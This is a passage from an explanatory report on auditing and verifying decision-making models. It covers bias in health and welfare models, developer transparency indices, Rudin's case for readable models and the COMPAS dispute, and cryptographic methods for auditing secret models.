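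The medical records showed that Black patients needed the extra care even more often. Black patients with scores at the 97th percentile had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for white patients with the same score. They also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with equal scores.

The cause was the label, the quantity the developer trained the model to predict. The model's stated goal was to identify people with complex health needs, but its label was a patient's total medical costs in the following year. The model predicted those costs about equally well for Black and white patients. Among patients in the top 5% of risk scores, actual costs averaged \$35,541 for Black patients and \$34,059 for white patients. But care for Black patients cost \$1,801 less per year than care for white patients with the same number of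 chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest reasons such as barriers to getting care and lower trust in the health system.

Accurate cost predictions can produce unequal treatment. Suppose, as a simplified example, that each chronic condition leads to \$2,000 of spending on a white patient and \$1,500 on a Black patient. A perfect cost model then predicts \$6,000 for both a white patient with three conditions and a Black patient with four, so the disparity cannot be fixed by making the predictions more accurate.

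Explanations of individual scores would probably not have exposed this. The inputs included detailed past costs, so a faithful explanation might have named "prior cost" as the main reason for a high score, which would seem sensible because sick people cost more to treat. To see the problem, a reader would need to know that the model also predicts cost, and that the same illness leads to different costs in the two groups.

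Each step of the study relied on different evidence:

| Finding | Evidence it required |
|---|---|
| Black patients were sicker at the same score | The model's outputs, and medical records that included race |
| The model predicted its actual target about equally well for both groups | The outputs, the definition of the label, and insurance claims |
| Equally sick Black patients had lower costs | Insurance claims and medical records |
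| A different label would select more Black patients | Data for training new models |

None of these steps required the model's weights. Obermeyer and colleagues write that outsiders can "only guess" why a model produces a disparity if they don't have its training data, objective and prediction method.

The researchers estimated the effect of a correction in several ways. In a simulation, they replaced white patients above the 97th percentile of the score with sicker Black patients from below it, until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. This raised the Black share of patients automatically identified from 17.7% to 46.5%. A real model could not make the same swaps, because they rely on health records from the year the score was meant to predict, which would not yet exist.

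The researchers also trained three models of their own, which differed only in the label. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the label was total cost, 21.0% when it was the cost of emergencies and hospital stays, and 26.7% when it was the number of chronic conditions that flared up. The last model was less accurate on cost. The patients it ranked highest accounted for 12.1% of all spending, compared with 16.5% for the model trained on total cost, but they had 14.8% of the chronic conditions that flared up, compared with 10.5%.

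Doctors, who could enrol patients at their discretion, corrected little of the disparity. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected if the hospital had chosen at random among patients with the same scores.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers then developed a new label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. They kept the inputs and training process the same, so the model became fairer but no easier to understand.

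### Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model

Obermeyer and colleagues worked with a hospital that already had the records, but journalists studying a model used in Rotterdam had to obtain them. The city had used the model to score welfare recipients' risk of fraud and help decide whom to investigate. Lighthouse Reports and WIRED obtained the model and its training data and published their findings in 2023. The model used 315 inputs and gave higher risk scores to women, parents and people who weren't fluent in Dutch.

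The journalists could in principle have found those differences by submitting profiles of invented people, but that wouldn't have shown them what the inputs meant. Some inputs came from caseworkers' written comments, for example on a person's appearance. The city had reduced each comment to a 1 if a caseworker had written something and a 0 if not, so praise and criticism had the same effect on the score. A tester who changed this field from 0 to 1 would see the score change but wouldn't know that the 1 could stand for a compliment.

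The training data also showed that the model had learned to predict fraud from people whom the city had already investigated. How a city picks its cases can distort such a model. Suppose 10% of the people in each of two districts break the rules. In one district, the city investigates people at random and finds violations in 10% of cases. In the other, it investigates only people whom neighbours have reported, and finds violations in 30%. A model trained on these cases will rate people in the second district as three times as risky. Its outputs would look the same if people there actually broke the rules three times as often, so only a record of how the city chose its cases could reveal the mistake.

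### How much developers disclose

Developers of large general-purpose models publish much less than this kind of investigation needs. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, giving one point for each piece of information a company adequately disclosed. Two team members scored every indicator independently and agreed 89.4% of the time. Seven companies wrote their own reports, and the team compiled reports for the other six. All 13 could then respond, which raised scores by almost 10 points on average. A score therefore partly depends on how much effort a company puts into answering.

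The average was about 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were in the middle. The table gives average scores for some of the topics.

| Topic | Average score |
|---|---|
| Properties of the training data, such as size and languages | 15% |
| How much people use the model, and for what | 25% |
| Computing power, energy and emissions | 26% |
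| How the company acquired its data | 31% |
| Risks and risk evaluations | 32% |
| Release process, such as change logs and terms of use | 69% |
| Safeguards for products built on the model | 75% |

No developer disclosed how much its model's training data overlap with the tests used to evaluate it. Suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 test questions correctly, but 400 of the questions were in its training data and it got all of those right. It then answered 500 of the other 600 correctly, so its score on questions it had not seen is 83%, not 90%. A customer who reran the full test would get 90% again, so repeating a developer's published test can confirm the score without showing how well the model answers new questions.

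Companies also disclosed more about what their models can do than about what might go wrong. Of the 13 companies, 12 published capability evaluations, but only four evaluated risks before release and published the results at release, and only three published evidence of how well their safeguards work. Wan and colleagues point out that good capability results help sell a product, while reporting risks could expose a company to lawsuits. Copyright litigation gives companies a similar reason to keep quiet about training data. IBM disclosed nearly everything on the list, so a company can do this, though IBM may face less pressure than the makers of the most widely used chatbots.

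The average was 58 in 2024, but the two averages aren't directly comparable because only 9 of the 100 indicators stayed the same, many became stricter, and the set of companies changed. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026), which covered the index in October 2026 as the current edition, advises caution for the same reason. Some companies did become more secretive. AI21 Labs published its training compute, energy use and emissions in 2024 but not in 2025, even though its total score was one of the highest. The scores describe the companies' flagship models as of May 2025, such as Claude 4 and Grok 3, which newer models have since replaced.

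Releasing a model's weights does not guarantee good documentation. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba released the weights of their models in the index but averaged only 30 points. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the account of training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI requires. An auditor with white-box access to these models may still be unable to find out what data they were trained on.

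Smaller models have similar gaps. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 model cards on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. More than 90% described the model's architecture, evaluation metrics and computing requirements, but over 80% contained nothing about interpretability. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) found that a model's download count does not predict how complete its governance documentation is. Whether safety terms were present depended more on which company made the model.

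*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* also criticises safety sections that warn a model "may generate harmful content" without describing any test or failure. That warning is true of almost any language model, so it doesn't help a verifier choose between two of them. Many model cards also omit which other models were involved in training, for instance by generating training data. A developer who builds on the model then can't tell whether its refusals of certain requests came from its maker or from another company's model.

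### Are the documents accurate, and do people use them?

A complete card can still be wrong. The studies above mostly measure what developers disclose, and there is much less evidence on whether those disclosures are true. Outsiders checked Epic's figures for its first sepsis model, and the figures turned out to depend on how Epic defined sepsis. They weren't false, but a hospital needed that definition to interpret them.

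Definitions can change a figure even more. Meta reports that training Llama 4 emitted 1,999 tons of greenhouse gases under one accounting method and zero under another, which factors in its clean energy purchases.

Developers can also mislead by choosing which true results to publish. Suppose a lender measures its parity gap in twenty subgroups, finds a large gap in five, and reports only the other fifteen in its model card. An inspector could repeat all fifteen measurements without finding an error. To discover the omission, she would need the lender's full list of tests or would have to choose subgroups of her own. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) cites interviews in which developers were selective about which ethical issues they documented. According to *MetaGAI* (2026), a large study of model cards from 2024 found that the sections on evaluation and limitations were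 often missing or incomplete, and those are the sections a verifier needs most.

Even an accurate document may describe a model that is no longer in use. All 13 companies in the transparency index publish a change log, but six, including Amazon, Meta and xAI, disclose no protocol for numbering and retiring versions. Wan and colleagues warn that this makes it hard for developers who build on a model to be sure they have the right version. An inspector also needs to know when a lender has retrained its credit model so that she can repeat her measurements.

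More disclosure doesn't necessarily help, either. Earlier editions of the index gave companies credit for describing a language model's capabilities as broadly as "text generation", a description Wan and colleagues now consider useless. The 2025 edition instead gives credit for naming the capabilities the company specifically trained for. A company can still earn a point by explaining that it lacks some information and naming the party that has it, which tells an auditor whom to ask but leaves her without the information itself.

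Useful information can also be hard to find. For the six companies that sent no report, Wan and colleagues searched websites, model cards and papers, and had an AI agent do the same. On average, the agent found relevant information that the team had missed on 13 indicators per company, while the team found information that the agent had missed on 8. The team members study disclosure professionally and put weeks of work into the search, but they still missed a good deal of what the companies had published. The agent also returned material that only looked relevant, so experts had to check its findings.

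There is little evidence on how often people consult these documents or change their decisions because of them. Kennedy-Mayo and Gord report a concern that model cards suit practitioners and regulators better than the people a model affects. Simple certification labels are one proposed alternative, but the public would have to trust whoever awards them. *MetaGAI* cites a 2022 study in which interactive model cards helped users understand a model's behaviour. The finding that popular models are no better documented than obscure ones suggests that most people who download a model don't choose it for its card.

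## Should high-stakes decisions use models that people can read?

A lender that decides by five short rules needs no separate method to explain a refusal. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that organisations should use readable models for decisions that seriously affect people's lives, instead of trying to explain opaque ones.

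Her argument begins with a dilemma about explaining an opaque model with a simple formula. If the formula always gives the same answer as the model, the lender could use the formula and throw the model away. If it sometimes gives a different answer, it misdescribes the model in those cases. A formula that agrees with the model for 90% of applicants is wrong about the model's answers for the other 10%, and a refused applicant can't tell whether she is one of them.

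A more faithful formula tends to be longer. In the stroke study by Liu and Yang, an analyst's formulas had 42 terms and accounted, on average, for 95.9% of the variation in the models' predictions. GPT-6 Astra's formulas reached 97.6%, but they typically had 128 terms, which is more than most doctors could follow.

The dilemma is a weaker objection to explanations of single decisions. "You would have qualified with \$1,000 less debt" can be exactly true even though it couldn't replace the model. Rudin thinks such statements generally aren't enough for high-stakes decisions. The smallest change that would help may differ from person to person, and a decision-maker can't learn from the statement how to weigh facts that the model leaves out.

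### Are readable models less accurate?

Rudin calls it a myth that readable models are necessarily less accurate. She makes this claim mainly about tabular data, in which each input is a field with a clear meaning, such as age or number of missed payments. When her team worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the methods they tried differed by at most 1% in performance. Reading the models helped more than changing the method, because it led the team to mistakes in the data. In 2018, the credit-scoring company FICO ran a contest in which entrants had to build an opaque model of who would default and then explain it. Readable models did just as well as opaque ones, and Rudin's team won a prize with one.

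Much of this evidence comes from her own projects, but Liu and Yang's stroke models fit the same pattern. Their AUCs all fell between 0.789 and 0.794, and the neural networks had the lowest. By contrast, Epic's newer, more complex sepsis model did better than its older one, but hospitals can also adjust the newer model to their own records, so complexity may not be the reason.

Why would a readable model so often do as well? Rudin's answer is that a dataset usually allows many different models with nearly the best possible accuracy. Researchers call these models the Rashomon set. If $f^*$ is the most accurate model and $\varepsilon$ is a small tolerance, the set contains every model $f$ for which

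$$\text{error}(f) \le \text{error}(f^*) + \varepsilon$$

Suppose a lender's applicants fall into twenty equally common types. In each of ten types, 90% of applicants do the same thing, either repay or default. In each of the other ten, 52% repay. The most accurate model approves all ten of these closely split types and predicts correctly for 71% of applicants. Refusing one of them lowers accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, and refusing all ten lowers it by 2 points. There are 1,024 possible combinations of approvals and refusals for these ten types, and each gives a model that is 69% to 71% accurate. A test on 1,000 past applications would often fail to distinguish the best model from the worst. Most of the 1,024 models follow no simple pattern, but one might amount to a simple rule such as "approve anyone with fewer than two missed payments".

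This works because half the applicants are hard to predict. If every type were 90% predictable, each departure from the best model would lower accuracy by 4 points, and few models would come close to matching it. So the argument should apply better to loan defaults or reoffending than to recognising a horse in a photograph. Rudin presents it as a theory of why accurate readable models turn up in so many fields. Even where outcomes are hard to predict, it doesn't guarantee such a model, because a large set of good models could contain none that people can read.

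Someone also has to find the readable model, which can take a lot of computation. A program called CORELS searches for the list of if-then rules that minimises

$$\text{share of errors} + \lambda \times \text{number of rules}$$

With $\lambda = 0.01$, CORELS adds a rule only if doing so lowers the error rate by at least one percentage point. The number of possible rule lists is enormous, but CORELS can eliminate most of them without trying them. On a dataset of Florida defendants, it found the best list in under a minute.

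Rudin suggests a legal ban on deploying opaque models for certain high-stakes decisions when a readable model performs equally well. A weaker version would only require organisations that introduce opaque models to report how accurate the readable alternatives are.

### COMPAS and the dispute over fairness

Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a score from 1 to 10 that US courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. Its developer, Northpointe, kept the formula secret. Experts designed the score by hand, and based on its documentation, Rudin thinks the formula is simple enough that people could read it if Northpointe published it.

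Journalists still tested it from the outside. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (2016) describes how they used Florida's open-records law to get the scores of everyone assessed in Broward County in 2013 and 2014. They matched the scores with court and jail records and counted most new offences that led to a jail booking within two years as reoffending. The table compares 3,696 black and 2,454 white defendants. "Flagged" means a medium or high score.

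| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Share who reoffended | 51% | 39% |
| Share flagged, among those who did not reoffend | 45% | 23% |
| Share not flagged, among those who reoffended | 28% | 48% |
| Share who reoffended, among those flagged | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica saw bias in the second and third rows. Northpointe rejected this and applied a different criterion of fairness, that a score should mean the same thing in both groups. The figures in the last row roughly meet that criterion. In *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, criminologists outside the company also attacked ProPublica's statistics and concluded that it had failed to show racial bias.

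No score could have satisfied both sides, unless it made almost no mistakes or the groups reoffended equally often. Let $p$ be the share of a group that reoffends, $v$ the share of flagged defendants who reoffend, and $c$ the share of reoffenders whom the score flags. Then the share of non-reoffenders whom it flags is

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{1-v}{v}\times c$$

Suppose that, among both black and white defendants, 61% of those flagged reoffended ($v$) and 65% of those who reoffended were flagged ($c$). Because the groups reoffend at different rates, the score would still wrongly flag 44% of black and 27% of white defendants who did not reoffend. Publishing the formula for COMPAS wouldn't end this dispute, since the two sides disagree about which rates should be equal.

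### What secrecy kept hidden

Outsiders could also compare the accuracy of COMPAS with that of simpler models without seeing its formula. In ProPublica's data, its flags were right for 65% of defendants, while predicting that nobody would reoffend would have been right for 55%. CORELS produced this list from the Broward County data:

1. If the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
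2. Otherwise, if the defendant is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

Rudin reports that the three-rule list and COMPAS make each kind of error at similar rates. She also points out that nobody has an obvious way to make money from such a short list.

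Anyone can see that the list's first rule is questionable, because it predicts an arrest for a 19-year-old man with a clean record but not for a woman with the same record. Rudin and her co-authors don't recommend using the list, but they value it because people can criticise it. A readable model can still be unfair. In *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018) found that a model using only a defendant's age is as unfair as COMPAS by ProPublica's criterion.

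Secrecy made it harder to find out how COMPAS reached its scores. ProPublica calculated that black defendants were 45% more likely to get a higher score than white defendants of similar age, sex and criminal history who reoffended equally often. Rudin and colleagues objected that this result depends on how COMPAS uses age. The COMPAS guide for practitioners gave a formula that appears to lower the score by a fixed amount for each additional year of age.

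To check this, they plotted defendants' scores against their ages and looked at the lowest scores at each age. People with these scores should have no criminal record or other risk factors, so only age should affect their scores. If the formula were right, the lowest scores would lie along a straight line, but they formed a curve. The lowest general score fell by about 0.056 a year up to age 33, by 0.032 a year from 33 to 50, and by 0.021 a year after that.

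Rudin and colleagues say ProPublica wrongly assumed a straight-line effect of age. ProPublica's published regression actually sorts people into three age bands, but it has a similar weakness because it treats a 26-year-old and a 44-year-old alike. The reconstructed curve gives the younger person about 0.7 points more before Northpointe converts the result to the 1-to-10 scale. If the black defendants in a band are younger on average than the white ones, the regression will attribute some of the effect of age to race. After subtracting their estimate of the age effect, Rudin and colleagues found that COMPAS didn't necessarily depend on race beyond race's links with age and criminal history.

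That doesn't clear COMPAS, because Rudin and colleagues lacked many of the questionnaire answers behind the scores, including all those about work and education, which could stand in for race. They write that they can't verify their reconstruction. *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2020) reports that Northpointe later replied that the guide's formula was an "informal description". By then, the company was trying to make the model public under a patent.

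Defendants could not check their own scores either. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court required reports to warn judges that Northpointe had not disclosed how COMPAS weighs the factors, though the company says that every agency using COMPAS has full access to its logic. Rudin estimates that if staff enter 1% of 130 answers wrongly, more than half of all questionnaires will contain an error. The risk is lower for scores that use only some of the answers. The score for violent crime uses at most 26, so at that rate about 23% of those scores would rest on at least one wrong answer, compared with 3% for the rule list, which uses three facts. Rudin and colleagues found many people in Broward County with long criminal records and low scores, but they couldn't tell whether the low scores were mistakes.

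According to Rudin, COMPAS scores don't account for how serious the current charge is. A judge who doesn't know this might assume they do.

### The pneumonia model

A readable model can also reveal that its data are misleading. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes a readable model for predicting which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. In the model, having asthma lowered a patient's predicted risk of death.

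Pneumonia patients with asthma really did die less often in the data, because doctors knew they were at especially high risk and usually sent them straight to intensive care. If, for example, 15% of these patients would die with ordinary care and 5% with intensive care, while 10% of other patients die, the records would show asthma patients who received intensive care dying half as often as everyone else. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home would have denied asthma patients the treatment that had lowered their death rate.

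Testing the model on more records from the same hospitals would not have exposed the danger, because its predictions were correct for patients who got the usual care. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) explains more generally that models that fit the recorded outcomes equally well can imply different explanations of those outcomes and support different interventions. "Asthma protects against pneumonia" and "asthma patients get more care" both fit the hospitals' records. A person who reads the model sees the odd pattern but needs medical knowledge to tell which explanation is right.

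An inspector could also have found this pattern in an opaque model by submitting the same patient's record with and without asthma. Liu and Yang's auditor found most of the reversed risk factors in the stroke models through queries like this. The important step is to examine the effect of each field, and a readable model makes that easier. A readable model helps less if the misleading pattern involves something the records don't contain.

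### Can validation replace understanding?

The philosopher Alex John London argued in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that people ask more of AI than of medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and researchers are still unsure why lithium stabilises mood. Patients rely on these drugs because of evidence that they work. *Explainable AI does not provide the explanations end-users are asking for* (2023) makes the same comparison and calls rigorous validation "the only acceptable way" to assess a model's performance and biases. It still argues for transparency, so that people other than the developers can validate the model.

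The comparison with drugs is a strong objection to the idea that nobody should trust what they can't explain, but drug trials are a demanding standard. Researchers give the drug to some patients at random and compare their outcomes with those of the other patients, which measures the effect of using the drug. A test on old records only measures how well a model predicts outcomes under the care that patients already received. The pneumonia model could pass that test despite having learned a dangerous pattern about asthma. A trial in which some hospitals used the model and others didn't could have exposed the problem, but patients with asthma would have been harmed in the process. Reading the model first is a much safer way to look for such problems.

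Durán and Jongsma argue in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (2021) that a doctor can be justified in trusting a model's results if the process that produces them is reliable. They say people can establish this reliability without following the calculation, using evidence such as tests and the model's past record.

A model that is reliable in one place may not be reliable in another, though, as Epic's first sepsis model showed. Readable models have the same problem. Durán and Jongsma also accept that reliability isn't enough to justify a doctor in acting on a result, because ethical concerns remain even when the result is trustworthy. In lending, for example, a refused applicant may want to contest the decision, but a high average accuracy gives her no grounds to do so.

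### Do people notice a readable model's mistakes?

People who can see how a model works may be no better at catching its errors. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested this with 3,800 people in four experiments, reported in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018). Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model that calculated a weighted sum of either two or eight of each apartment's features. Some saw the weights and others saw only the predicted price. The predictions were the same, so any difference in behaviour had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

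In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the two-field model's weights were the best at guessing its predictions. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who used the eight-field model without seeing its weights, even though following the model would have made their estimates more accurate.

The researchers chose the last apartment to make the model fail. It had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model added \$350,000 for each bathroom, so it predicted far too high a price. People who saw the weights stayed closer to this bad prediction than people who didn't ($p = 0.003$). The same happened in a repeat of the experiment with 750 new people and lower prices ($p < 0.001$). For a slightly less odd apartment, with two bathrooms, the groups did not clearly differ in how far they moved from the prediction.

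Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that people who saw the model's weights overlooked the unusual apartment because they had too much to look at. Two further experiments support this. When participants wrote down their own estimates before seeing the model, those who saw the weights corrected its mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. When a note pointed out that an apartment was unusual, the disadvantage of seeing the weights essentially disappeared.

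The experiments tested people who were using a model and had not been asked to inspect it. Someone with time to inspect it could see "\$350,000 per bathroom" and predict poor estimates for apartments with many bathrooms before anyone relied on the model. The pneumonia researchers caught the asthma pattern by examining how the model used each field, not by judging one patient at a time. But a judge or loan officer with a queue of cases is in much the same position as the participants, so it would be a mistake to expect them to catch errors just because the model is readable.

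### Tasks that readable models can't do

No model that a person can follow from start to finish can hold a conversation, summarise a contract or write software. Rudin's proposed requirement applies only where an equally accurate readable model exists, so it doesn't cover these tasks.

She does think that readability can extend beyond tabular data, and gives the example of an image classifier that compares parts of a photo with parts of its training photos. It might classify a bird as a clay-coloured sparrow because the head and throat resemble those of sparrows in the training photos. The classifier adds up these similarities to reach its answer, and it was about as accurate as the opaque networks it came from. A person can read the final sum, but a deep neural network still calculates how similar two heads are, so the model is more readable than an ordinary network but not fully readable.

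The limit matters less for decisions that organisations already make from forms. A lender may not need an opaque model to weigh twenty fields, even if only an opaque model can write an essay. The lender could also use a language model to extract the fields from an applicant's letters and a readable model to decide, but it would have to test the extraction separately.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

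Amsterdam's welfare department tried something close to what Rudin recommends. Its model, Smart Check, flagged welfare applications that might contain mistakes and deserve investigation. Lighthouse Reports analysed the model in a 2025 joint investigation with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw.

Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine. This type of model learns a curve for each field that shows how much each value raises or lowers the score, then adds up these effects, sometimes with extra terms for pairs of fields. Smart Check used 15 fields, which did not include the applicant's gender, nationality or ethnic background. According to Lighthouse Reports, the city chose it over more opaque alternatives and consulted academics and a council of welfare recipients, which sharply criticised the project.

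The city was also unusually open. When the journalists requested its code and documents in January 2023, it complied immediately. In other investigations, they had fought for over a year to get similar material. The city disclosed several versions of the model and data on the results those versions had produced for real applicants.

Before using the model on live cases, the city ran it on applications from 2021 and 2022 and had staff check the ones it flagged. The results for the first version differed by nationality:

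| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share wrongly flagged, among those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share wrongly flagged, among those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

As with COMPAS, whether the model was fair depends on the criterion. The last row would suggest that it was unfair to Dutch applicants. The city chose the measure in the second row because it wanted to spread needless investigations evenly. By that measure, non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely than Dutch applicants to be wrongly flagged for investigation, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one.

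The city then changed the weight of each past case in training. It gave less weight to non-Western applicants who had needed investigation and more to those who had not, and did the reverse for Western applicants. On the same test applications, this almost removed the gap between Western and non-Western applicants. It also widened the gap in the share of flagged people who had done nothing wrong, and made the model less fair to full-time parents. The City of Amsterdam wrote in the Dutch register of government algorithms that the model treated groups more equally than current practice on almost all sensitive characteristics, and was better than staff at assessing applications.

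From June to August 2023, the city used the corrected model on all incoming applications. The model's bias had reversed. It was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than others, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. The city had hoped the model would reduce the number of investigations and increase the share that found a problem. Instead, the number rose, and the share was barely different from what caseworkers had achieved. In late November 2023, the city announced that it would shelve the project.

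The model failed partly because more than half the cases in its training data had needed investigation, whereas staff normally flagged about 7% of people. It therefore greatly overestimated how many people needed investigation. The city could have offset this by raising the score required to flag someone. Lighthouse Reports found the reversed bias harder to explain, even with the code and documents.

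The journalists could read how the model scored an application, but they had to rely on the city's figures to learn whom it wrongly flagged. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so the journalists designed tests, and the city ran them and returned the totals. When the city repeated parts of its earlier analysis, it couldn't fully reproduce its own results.

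## Can a model be verified while its developer keeps it secret?

The journalists who studied Smart Check could have tests run on records that they weren't allowed to see, but they had to trust Amsterdam to run them properly. Commercial developers are usually more secretive than the city and won't show outsiders the model either.

### Why developers keep models secret

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it could help malicious actors and some, such as information about computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Developers also worry that someone will steal a model's weights, and many hold personal data that they can't lawfully share. These are stronger reasons for withholding information from the public than from an auditor.

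| Reason | Why not tell the public? | Does it apply to an auditor? |
|---|---|---|
| Trade secrets | Rivals could copy the methods | Less, if she signs a confidentiality agreement and doesn't work for rivals |
| Theft of weights | Anyone could run the model without its safeguards | Only if she gets her own copy, which a thief could target |
| Misuse | Details of weaknesses help attackers | Hardly, if she leaves those details out of her public report |
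| Privacy | Records may identify people | Often, because privacy law can restrict sharing with her too |

Secrecy can also spare a company embarrassment or lawsuits. According to an opinion column in Financial Express, evaluators shouldn't publish instructions for misusing a model, but companies shouldn't be the ones to decide what counts as dangerous. The column suggests that an independent reviewer with security expertise decide what to leave out of the public report. The report would still include the evaluator's conclusion, the reasons for any omissions, and any serious disagreement with the company.

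### Research interfaces and secure rooms

An auditor can study a model without getting a copy of it. Casper and colleagues describe de facto white-box access, in which the developer's computers run the auditor's programs on the model, such as a probe for applicants' sex, and send back only the results.

The developer has to limit the results an auditor can take out of the system, because activations can reveal weights. Suppose one layer turns a list of 4,096 numbers into another list of 4,096 by taking weighted sums, which requires about 16.8 million weights. An auditor who records the layer's input and output for 4,096 sufficiently different inputs can solve for every weight. Those recordings would contain about 34 million numbers, while a probe's accuracy is a single number. A cap on how much data leaves the system can therefore protect the weights and still let the auditor do most of her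 work.

A secure room serves a similar purpose for documents and code. The auditor reads them on the developer's premises, using the developer's devices, and takes away only what the developer has cleared. Experts in US patent cases often inspect the opposing side's source code under similar conditions.

Auditors also need to keep their test questions secret, because a developer that knows the questions can train its model on them. Secure computation lets two parties calculate a result without showing each other their inputs, so an auditor can test a model without seeing its weights or revealing her questions. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes the use of secure computation for a confidential biosecurity benchmark, where the computation took just over a minute. It also quotes three Google DeepMind researchers, who write that "Google cannot see the evaluator's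 test prompts" and expect this guarantee to matter most for cybersecurity and for tests by government bodies.

None of this guarantees that the auditor is testing the model that customers use.

### Proving a claim about secret weights

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A lender could use such proofs in three steps.

1. It commits to its model by publishing a short code, computed from the weights and a secret random number. Nobody can work out the weights from the code, and the lender can't find different weights that match it.
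2. It proves a statement about the committed model, such as "the parity gap on this dataset is below 5 points".
3. When it decides on an application, it proves that the committed model produced the decision.

A small example shows how it is possible to prove something about a hidden number. Suppose the model is a weighted sum, and the lender wants to prove that the weight on sex is zero. It commits to that weight, $w$, by publishing

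$$C = g^{w} h^{s} \bmod p$$

where $p$ is a prime number, $g$ and $h$ are public numbers, and $s$ is a random number that the lender keeps secret. "Mod $p$" means taking the remainder after division by $p$. If $w$ is zero, then $C$ is simply $h^s$, so the lender only has to show that it knows a power of $h$ that gives $C$.

Take $p=23$, $g=2$, $h=3$ and $s=4$. The lender publishes $C = 12$, the remainder of $3^4 = 81$. It then picks another secret random number, 5, and sends the inspector $T = 13$, the remainder of $3^5 = 243$. The inspector replies with a random challenge, say 3. The lender returns $z = 5 + 3 \times 4 = 17$, which it can shorten to 6 because the remainders of the powers of 3 repeat every 11 steps. The inspector checks whether

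$$h^{z} = T \times C^{3} \bmod p$$

Both sides equal 16, so the lender passes. The inspector learns nothing about $s$, because the random 5 hides it. If the weight were not zero, the lender could pass only by guessing the challenge in advance. Its chance would be one in eleven here, and practically zero with the enormous numbers that real systems use. With numbers that large, the lender also can't work out which power of $h$ equals $g$. If it could, it would be able to cheat.

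The lender's proof of a parity gap has to cover every step of the model's calculation for every application in the dataset, and then the count of approvals. Software turns these steps into equations and combines them into polynomials, which lets the inspector check them all at a few random points. Two different polynomials of degree at most $d$ agree at no more than $d$ points. If there are $q$ points to choose from, a false claim passes a check with probability at most $d/q$. With a degree of one million and $10^{38}$ points, that probability is at most 1 in $10^{32}$.

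The third step would address the risk that a company replaces its model after the audit, a problem that made Yan and Zhang's manipulation-proof audits need so many queries. If the lender has to prove that each decision came from the committed model, it can't switch models unnoticed. To save effort, it could prove only the decisions that an inspector picks at random afterwards. If it had used another model for 1% of applicants, a check of 300 decisions would catch at least one such case 95% of the time. A lender that retrains its model has to publish a new commitment and prove the parity gap again.

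### What such proofs cost and leave open

Proving that a calculation was done correctly takes far more computation than doing it. *FairProof*, the 2024 system that certifies fairness around individual applicants, needed minutes per certificate for networks with only about ten hidden units. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) introduced ZkAudit, which handles image classifiers and simple recommender systems. ZkAudit also proves that the committed weights came from training on a committed dataset, so an auditor can ask questions about the training data. The developer must reveal the model's architecture but can keep its weights and data secret.

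*OATH* (2024), a system for proving group fairness, works on networks with tens of millions of weights. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) handles much larger models. It proves a single run of a language model with 13 billion weights in under 15 minutes, and the proof is smaller than 200 kilobytes. At that speed, proving the model's runs on 2,000 applications one after another would take about 500 hours, or three weeks. That might be acceptable for an annual audit, but a chatbot runs its model once for nearly every word fragment it writes, so proving every answer would be impractical.

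Even a perfect proof covers only the stated requirement on the stated data. If the lender chooses the dataset, it can pick applicants among whom the gap is small. The inspector can prevent this by choosing the applications herself after the lender has committed to its model. She also needs to know that the records are true, since the proof doesn't show that the applicants exist.

A proof can also show that a model meets the wrong requirement. The developer of the health model that Obermeyer and colleagues studied could have proved that it predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients. Similarly, a lender's proof that its model gives no weight to sex doesn't rule out discrimination by postcode. These proofs also can't cover requirements that nobody can define formally, such as not deceiving users.

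### Assessors inside the company

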